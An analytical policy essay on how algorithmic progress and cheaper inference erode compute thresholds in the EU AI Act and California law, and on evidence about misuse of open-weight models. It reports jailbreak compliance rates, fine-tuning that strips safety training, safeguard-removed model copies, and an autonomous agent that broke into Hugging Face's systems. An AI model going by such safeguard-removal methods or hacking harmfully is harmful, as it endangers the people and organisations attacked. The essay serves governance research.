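Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. The best-known estimate of g is about 3. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used this estimate in October 2026. But Epoch's data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the long first phase of training, so they miss the later training that produces today's reasoning models.

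Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted the equation

capability = k ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone would give a g of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models alone would give 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

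The important figure for a legal threshold is how much compute anyone needs to reproduce an existing capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast that amount fell from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute required. The median line shows a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The author prefers the median because a few unusual models distort it less, and expects a drop of about 20-fold over the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

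Anson Ho, who worked on the estimates of 3 and 6, gave a best guess of about 10 in February 2026, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI published this figure, which includes training after the first phase. The formal estimates capture that later training poorly.

There may be no single g. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, while an earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more at larger scales, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Epoch AI converts their results to a g of 2.2 for models of about 10^23 FLOP. If they are right, the compute needed for a capability will probably fall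 from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP faster than it falls to a level available to a university or a hobbyist. But their experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate a long way.

Developers also differ at any given time in how much compute they need to reach the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold. An efficient developer could therefore stay below a threshold while a competitor training an equally capable model goes well above it.

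### The time until a capability falls below a threshold

Suppose a capability first takes C FLOP to train and the law's threshold is T. After t years the same capability takes C/g^t. It reaches the threshold when C/g^t = T, which gives

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

If C is 10^26, T is 10^25 and g is 3, then t = 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years. Other estimates of g change the answer considerably:

| Yearly gain g | Where the estimate comes from | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
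|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 3.3 years |
| 2.2 | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.9 years |
| 3 | Epoch AI, pretraining to 2023 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's 2026 best guess | 1 year |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

The date is too uncertain for legislators to plan around, but even at the slowest rate in the table, the tenfold margin lasts only about as long as the EU AI Act took to go from proposal to final approval.

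At least one capability seems to have fallen below the EU's threshold faster than most of these rates imply. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 came close to on some benchmarks, took 4 × 10^25. With a g of 3, the compute needed for a capability would take 15 months to fall from 4 × 10^25 FLOP to the threshold. DeepSeek released R1, with downloadable weights, within months of o1. The o1 figure is speculative, though, and distillation may explain part of the reduction in compute.

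### How the exemptions widen

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold originally separated the best models from the rest. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With a g of 3, matching it in December 2026 would take about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

GPT-4's abilities look modest now, so that case hardly matters for misuse. The same fall in training compute would matter much more if a model that can help someone build a biological weapon first appeared at 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act would require its developer to assess and reduce that risk. A little over two years later, again with a g of 3, another developer could train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publish the weights under a qualifying licence without having to assess the risk. The legislators withheld the exemption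 from systemic-risk models to prevent this kind of release.

A closed model of the same size would also avoid the systemic-risk duties. The open-source exemption makes the gap somewhat worse because it removes documentation that could help the Commission notice a capable model below the threshold, which the Commission must do before it can designate the model.

An open-weight model can match a closed one within months, but its developer still has the full duties if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with the same capability can fall under the exemption if it was trained with less compute than that.

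California's SB 53 has the same problem at a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have probably passed that level. The compute needed for a capability that first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below the threshold after about 18 months if g is 3, or about eight months if g is 10.

### Compute spent after pretraining

Developers can get more from a small model by training it further, especially with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models achieved roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The EU and California count this further training towards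 the total, but a tenfold gain would still be enough to lower the compute needed from 10^26 to 10^25 in one step. This gain shouldn't be counted on top of Ho's g of 10, which already includes such gains.

Neither jurisdiction's threshold counts compute used at inference, when a user can have a model reason for longer or sample many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP from a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 with enough inference compute. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the user has to pay for the extra compute at every use.

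Regulators can't easily fix this by counting inference compute toward the threshold. When a developer publishes weights, nobody knows how much compute others will later use to run them. A test before release could let the model use a lot of inference compute, but a developer below the threshold has no duty to run that test.

### The head start of the leading developers

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the companies with the most compute will reach a dangerous capability first, in models above the threshold, so society can prepare before others catch up.

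Pilz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of more efficient training, adapting an idea that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) applied to data. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance.

In a hypothetical example, a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed budget. One round of efficiency gains lets the large company develop a certain capability. The medium-sized firm can develop it after a second round, and the individual after a third. By then the large company has more advanced capabilities, because every round has improved its models too.

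Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the interval before other developers catch up to require leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Governments can also control the other things an attacker needs, they suggest, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Leading developers' stronger models can also be used to look for software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

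The evidence for the leaders' advantage is fairly good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute, and Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully catch up. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues, each year's new capabilities will first require five times as much compute as the previous year's, so they will take longer to fall below a fixed threshold, by about 18 months with a g of 3 or eight months with a g of 10. The leaders pull further ahead even though the models under the threshold keep improving.

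Publishing weights undermines the reply, because then nobody has to wait for training to become cheap. Pilz and colleagues call the resulting spread immediate and irreversible. There is no head start if a leading developer publishes its best model, and if a close follower publishes, the head start is only as long as the follower's lag in capability. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks weren't specific to hacking, and the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in October is at the low end of Amodei's range. Six or seven months may be long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute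 a vaccine.

A longer head start wouldn't help much where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for something a weaker model helped to design. Followers also catch up with the leaders once extra capability stops improving performance on a task, although the leaders can still run more copies of their models for defence.

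The reply also depends on the assumptions that dangerous capabilities first appear in large general-purpose models and that the developers notice them. Pilz and colleagues expect the first assumption to hold in most cases but mention specialised biology models as a possible exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. A similar model with dangerous uses could appear far below any of these thresholds, without an earlier, larger model in which developers could have noticed the danger.

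### What regulators are doing about their thresholds

The EU's legislators anticipated part of the problem. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law, though the Parliament or the Council can block it.

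The Commission has so far moved slowly on updating the compute threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In July the Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25.

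Governments and experts who agree that the threshold is outdated may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. They have a point, because more developers can now afford 10^25 FLOP, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Many of these will be far behind the frontier. But a single threshold can't both single out the most advanced models, as the phrase "state of the art" suggests, and cover every model above a fixed level of danger. For the first goal, the Commission would have to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, and for the second it would have to lower it as algorithms improve. Raising it also makes the law depend more on the leading developers' head start, since more of the models that follow theirs will be exempt.

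American proposals also differ. California's AB 1 would lower SB 53's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise the federal threshold but not lower it. As the table above shows, California's tenfold cut would extend coverage of the same capabilities by 2.1 years if g is 3 and by one year if g is 10. After that, the legislature would have to cut the threshold again.

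Each cut to the threshold brings in smaller developers, including universities and start-ups whose models are mostly harmless, and makes the rule harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that no government monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, regulating by training compute would probably stop working.

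## How cheaper running costs change who can misuse a released model

People who download a published model avoid the cost of training it, but they still have to run it. The largest open-weight models need a server that few people own, so most users rent one or pay a company to host the model. Either supplier can cut them off. Smaller models run on a gaming PC, with no supplier involved. As running costs fall, people can run more capable models on their own hardware, so an exemption for the developers of those models matters more.

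### What running a model takes

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to generate text at a useful speed. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common format. Moonshot AI trained the model to work with most of its weights at four bits, so the files total only 1.56 terabytes.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Almost every layer contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and only 16 of them handle any one token. This saves computation but not memory. As the chipmaker AMD (2026) explains, different tokens can need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded.

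Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 for K3. Generating a billion tokens, enough text for several thousand books, would take 2 × 10^20 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 1.9 × 10^25 that training K3 may have taken. Far more people can therefore afford to run such a model than to train one.

The number of tokens depends on the task. A short factual answer may take a hundred. Reasoning models use more because they write out their working before they answer, as K3 always does. Agents use many more because they work through instructions, notes and results over many steps. When Moonshot tested K3 on web research, it let the agent's text build up to 300,000 tokens before condensing it.

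### The price of running Kimi K3

The newest accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, have 288 gigabytes of memory each. K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes, so it takes six accelerators to hold them. AMD tested K3 on a server with eight accelerators. Each holds 205 gigabytes of weights, slightly more than an eighth of the total, because some weights have to be on every accelerator. The text that the model is working on also needs memory, and a text of a million tokens takes up another 15 gigabytes on each accelerator.

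Older accelerators have less memory, so K3 needs more of them. A user's summary on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page puts the minimum at eight Nvidia B300s or sixteen B200s. Another user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes successfully running K3 on two servers with chips from the generation before the B200.

A B300 GPU rented for $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Eight of them would cost $86.80 an hour, or about $62,500 for 30 days. Using sixteen older H200s instead would cost more, about $110 an hour at $6.88 each.

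### How fast the cost falls

Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks, the price per token of models that reached a fixed score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, which ends in March 2025, so they may not have lasted.

*The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) reports a slower price decline of about 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. This estimate is the better guide to what a misuser would pay because it uses the price of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token, so it accounts for models that write much more text to reach the same score.

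If the cost of a job falls by a factor of r each year, a job that costs C today will cost C/r^t in t years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, so r is 1.49 for hardware alone. The table applies this rate and Thompson's to the cost of a month on the K3 server.

| Assumption | r | December 2026 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
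|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 itself, on better hardware | 1.49 | $62,500 | $42,000 | $28,000 | $19,000 |
| A newer model equal to K3, slow estimate | 5 | $62,500 | $12,500 | $2,500 | $500 |
| A newer model equal to K3, fast estimate | 10 | $62,500 | $6,250 | $625 | $63 |

The lower two rows apply only if somebody trains a more efficient model with K3's abilities and publishes the weights. They probably also overstate the savings for someone who runs a model privately. Thompson attributes part of the price decline to economic forces, and a private user gains nothing when competing hosts cut their profit margins. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that the prices of openly licensed models had fallen much less than prices across all models.

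The projection leaves out shortages, which are currently raising costs. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that B300 rents have risen more than 60% since the chip's launch, while the price of a token has fallen by nearly 60% since May. Nvidia told investors that cheaper tokens had increased use so much that demand for chips rose. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted prices, shows the median rent for the newest accelerators rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, but a model of K3's size needs the newest kind, which became more expensive.

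Over a longer period, rents have fallen. IntuitionLabs cites an index in which the hourly rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. This decline of about 1.5-fold a year is close to Epoch AI's hardware figure. But in late November an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, so the decline had stopped for the time being.

The table also leaves out idle time, the wages of anyone who can keep such a server running, and any growth in the number of tokens a job needs. It does not include the cost of what an attacker needs besides a model, such as laboratory equipment.

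### From the data centre to the gaming PC

According to Epoch AI, a gaming PC with one top graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500 at the time of the analysis. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index in December 2024, and less than eight months later Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, which fits on such a card, scored 53. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be longer. Its data end in August 2025.

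A more recent forecast is for slower progress. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman, who runs models on his own hardware, predicted that a model running on an RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, in late 2027. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model before K3, but was already behind the best closed models. Osman called his estimate conservative, and Epoch AI's trend implies an earlier date.

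Compression alone won't put K3 on a gaming PC. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, which leaves less than a tenth of a bit for each of K3's parameters, and Moonshot has already taken the easy step of compressing them to four bits. The progress comes from new, smaller models with better training, often with a larger model as teacher. In AI Engineer's transcript, Osman says that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters now beats the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 from a year and a half earlier. The investor Tunguz reports that a Google model small enough for a phone matches GPT-4o, which came out 23 months before it. He bases this on a single old coding test, which is weak evidence of how the model handles harder work.

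Someone who wants to run K3 itself at home can save money by accepting slower output. A contributor to Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page proposed a server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory for most of the weights, plus some graphics cards for the rest. That server has to read about 52 gigabytes of weights for every token. Featherless, which sells hosted access to K3, calculates that reading 576 gigabytes a second allows at most 11 tokens per second, which is tolerable for overnight jobs but not for an agent. The company has a reason to discourage people from running K3 themselves, but its arithmetic is right. Memory is also getting more expensive, and Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites a forecast that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027.

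### The loss of a point of control

A company that hosts an open-weight model has much the same control over its customers as the developer of a closed one. A cloud company that only rents out servers usually doesn't see the requests, but it knows who pays and can end the rental. When people run a model on their own machines, no such company is involved. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have made it easy to run smaller models this way, and that cloud companies can't monitor this use.

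Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that at least one major provider already had the basic technology for fifteen of them in commercial use. Controls outside the model, such as account checks, can keep working after someone has fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals. But Ansari rated the measures only for commercial providers, and measures that depend on a platform stop working when the model runs on private hardware.

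An exemption can come to cover more capable models without any change to its text. EU legislators agreed on their open-source exemption in December 2023. Mistral 7B, released that autumn and small enough to run on a gaming PC, scored 18% on a graduate-level science test, according to Epoch AI's data. Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 71% in July 2025. It has about three billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb it would have to be trained on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Because it also has a permissive licence, its developer can probably claim the same exemption that was open to Mistral 7B, even though the newer model is far more capable and also runs without a hosting provider.

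Models that stay below a compute threshold also tend to be cheap to run, because training compute and the computation per token both depend on the number of active parameters. K3 probably falls under the full systemic-risk duties in the EU, and it needs a data centre to run. Most duties do not apply to the start-up's ten-billion-parameter model in the earlier comparison, which at four bits per parameter would take up five gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

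Supporters of the exemption can answer that it applies to developers but not hosts. That is correct, but a legislator could reasonably be more relaxed about developers when people depended on hosts, because hosts provided a second safeguard. When a model runs on a laptop, nearly the only safeguard is the developer's work before publication. Gomes would focus instead on chips, using hardware that can verify what it runs. That would take years to help because people already own many chips without this feature.

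Being able to run a model privately is also one of the main benefits of open weights, especially in countries with little computing infrastructure. Gomes cites a count by other researchers in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered AI accelerators. In the rest, small models on local hardware may be the only alternative to sending data abroad. A rule meant to keep capable models in data centres would take this option away from legitimate users, and Gomes expects some of them would turn to unsupervised or foreign services.

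### One question and a sustained campaign

High running costs protect against some kinds of misuse more than others. A person who wants dangerous advice needs one good answer, perhaps 10,000 tokens long including the model's reasoning. An automated campaign, such as fraud against many victims with an agent assigned to each, might use a billion tokens. The table combines these illustrative round numbers with Featherless's limit for ordinary memory and a speed of 370 tokens per second, which the user summary on Moonshot's page reports for K3 on recent Nvidia hardware.

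| | One answer, 10,000 tokens | Campaign, 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Private server with ordinary memory | 15 minutes | 2.9 years |
| Rented server with eight accelerators | 27 seconds | 31 days |
| Rent for that time | Less than $1 | About $65,000 |

A server can handle many requests at once, so a well-organised campaign would take less time and money than this. Someone with one question would have to rent the server for at least as long as the model takes to load, but that still costs little. Running costs were therefore never much of an obstacle to asking a single harmful question. Publishing the weights was the decisive step, and cheaper inference changes little. For a campaign, the cost is a real obstacle, and because of it, anyone who wants to use a model like K3 on that scale at present needs an account with some supplier.

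The most demanding uses may also need ever more inference. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reasoning models depend on it. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepted the point but thought Ord underestimated how fast costs fall, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Thompson supports both of them. Thompson found that the price of reaching any given score fell steeply, but that much of the progress in scores came from more expensive models.

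The disagreement matters less for misuse than it might seem, because Ord is discussing the best performance available at any time and Denain a fixed level of performance. If a harm requires a fixed level of skill, such as writing a convincing fraudulent message, running a capable enough model will eventually cost very little. If an attacker has to outdo defenders who use the newest models, as in much of computer security, last year's cheap model may not be enough, and the attacker will keep needing expensive hardware.

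Large-scale misuse may not remain visible. Renting one server for a month is unremarkable. According to Eastmoney, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, now handles 35 times as many tokens a week as a year ago, so a billion tokens hardly stands out. Suppliers' capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that worldwide capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. After a complaint, a supplier can still trace a rented server to an account and shut the server down, which nobody can do with a private machine. But an attacker who fears this can run a weaker model at home, so the supplier's control works best against people who need the largest models.

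## Evidence on misuse and defence with open-weight models

People already misuse open-weight models, most clearly to make sexual images of others without their consent. In simulated cyberattacks, the best open-weight model now performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic restricts access to. But misuse of an open model doesn't necessarily add harm, since the same person might have done it with a closed model or an older tool. An exemption causes added harm only if, without it, the developer would have released the model more safely or kept it private. There is direct evidence of misuse, mostly indirect evidence of added harm, and almost no evidence about the effect of exemptions.

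### The marginal-risk framework

The usual method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors include academics and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. They adapted the method from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

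1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abuse imagery.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm despite those defences. The comparison can be with older tools or with a closed model, whose safeguards may also fail.
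5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added harm, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or running costs will fall.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Four, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. None of the six was therefore enough on its own to show that open models had increased the danger to society, though this didn't make the studies wrong.

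Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had free tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it fails. The researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had successfully used an open model for the purpose, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. For sexual images made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak.

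The low estimate for software flaws explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions seemed reasonable in February 2024. That July, a US government agency likewise recommended monitoring the evidence rather than restricting open weights, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Events in 2026 have put both assumptions in doubt.

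The framework has limits, which its creators acknowledge. It covers only known kinds of misuse and doesn't weigh the harm of a release against the benefits, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to publish.

### Documented misuse

The best evidence that open models add harm concerns fake sexual images. People made these with Photoshop before generative AI, and by 2020 users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler techniques. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models made the problem worse because people could adapt them to depict a particular person and then share the adapted model with others who had no technical skill. They cite several incidents with identifiable victims. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests, whereas users of an open one can easily get around its restrictions.

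Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it too late to stop them from spreading. They favoured action against models built specifically for such images, and against the distribution of the images. They also warned that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police. Their review describes the situation in early 2024 and doesn't estimate what share of the harm came from open models.

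A recent hacking case is less clear. Intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. In their joint report, the committees argue for reducing American reliance on Chinese models and treat the breaches as an early warning. If the press accounts are right, this is serious criminal use of an open-weight model. Whether the model added harm depends on whether the attacker would have failed with conventional tools or a closed model, which is much harder to find out.

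Even identifying the model can be difficult. When Hugging Face announced in July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, its staff didn't know whether the agent ran on a closed model or an open one. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its closed models were responsible. OpenAI had records and came forward, but nobody keeps central records for a downloaded model. The number of known incidents therefore probably understates misuse of open models, and comparing it with the number for closed models would be misleading.

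No one has traced a catastrophe to an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues said the same in July 2025 but warned against taking it as proof of safety, because the models were improving quickly and developers might recognise a dangerous one only after people had misused it.

### Tests of hacking ability

Most of the evidence comes from testing what models can do, because criminals rarely explain their methods. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones.

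The gap was smaller by the following summer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer of the longer tests.

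One of these simulations, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on this network and on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The institutes published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which AISI published on 8 December, tested the successor, K3.1 Pro, on newer and better-protected networks. The scores on those networks come from *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

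| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | K3: 0 | Most capable models: 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | GLM-5.2: 11; K3: 17 | Most capable American models: 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in 10 attempts | K3: 1 | Two most capable models: 6 and 7 |
| Doing Life, a small corporate network, complete attacks in 10 attempts | K3.1 Pro: 3 | Mythos 5: 2 |
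| Harder version of Doing Life | K3.1 Pro: succeeded once | Mythos 5: came close |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network | K3.1 Pro: failed | Mythos 5: failed; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded |

With only ten attempts, three successes against two is no real difference, so the result suggests that K3.1 Pro is about as good as Mythos 5 on these networks but doesn't show that it is better. No one was defending the networks, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended organisation.

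The results still count against the low estimate of 2024. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about 42 dollars. According to Martin, the US government had ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, anyone could download a model that matched it in these tests. People whom Anthropic would have turned away now have an unmonitored alternative, which clearly increases access to hacking ability. How much damage follows depends on the attackers and on how well their targets have prepared.

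Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data to keep its hacking ability at the level of existing open models. But AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to perform this well, so on these tests the filtering didn't achieve its aim. An unfiltered version might have done even better.

Most comparisons of this kind also understate one advantage that open models give a misuser. In the tests of K3 and GLM-5.2, the examiners wanted to measure maximum ability, so they used versions of the closed American models with filters and other outer safeguards switched off. The public can't use those versions, so someone choosing a model for an attack would be comparing K3 with a closed model that blocks at least some requests.

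### Refusals, and what is known about biology

Tests of safeguards often compare Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. CAISI found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. But the American models in the study included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the difference probably has more to do with how each company trained its models than with whether it published the weights.

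Refusals also depend heavily on how a request is worded. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a stated malicious purpose, even when examiners used publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks but had no stated malicious purpose. This difference is partly unavoidable, since a security company may legitimately ask for the same thing as a criminal.

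GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI tested the model with its refusal training in place and describes the results as a lower bound on misuse. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. A good refusal score is therefore reassuring about accidental or casual misuse, but it is little evidence of how well a model would resist a determined misuser.

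Fine-tuning can also undo the safety training of closed models. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) did this to a closed OpenAI model, using the company's own fine-tuning service, and to Meta's open Llama 2. The provider of a closed model can at least inspect the data that customers submit and close their accounts. Still, a fair estimate of the marginal risk of open models has to compare them with closed models as they are, including their failures.

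That comparison is mostly missing for biology. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. These results are reassuring about the models of that time, but they don't show whether models nearly three years newer give an advantage. A test of what current open-weight models add would have to measure whether people using them succeed at more of the practical work.

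### Precautions before release

A developer can answer some of these questions before it releases a model's weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for further safety testing. Its staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks in biology and hacking, to test it as a capable misuser might run it. In its own paper on the tests, OpenAI reported that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model it had already released, but that it might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models and published the weights that August.

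This is a much better test than measuring refusals. However, OpenAI was judging its own product by its own standard, and Petropoulos and colleagues object that the standard changes with every release, because each new model becomes part of what "already exists". For example, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 in tests on The Last Ones and K3 reached step 17, which one could call a modest addition. K3.1 Pro is in turn an improvement on K3. A series of developers could each truthfully report a small marginal risk while the abilities available to everyone grew a great deal. Comparing each release with the models available at a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival, would show this cumulative growth.

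Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more durable than refusal training, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about biology with dangerous uses. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Filtering caused no loss of unrelated abilities.

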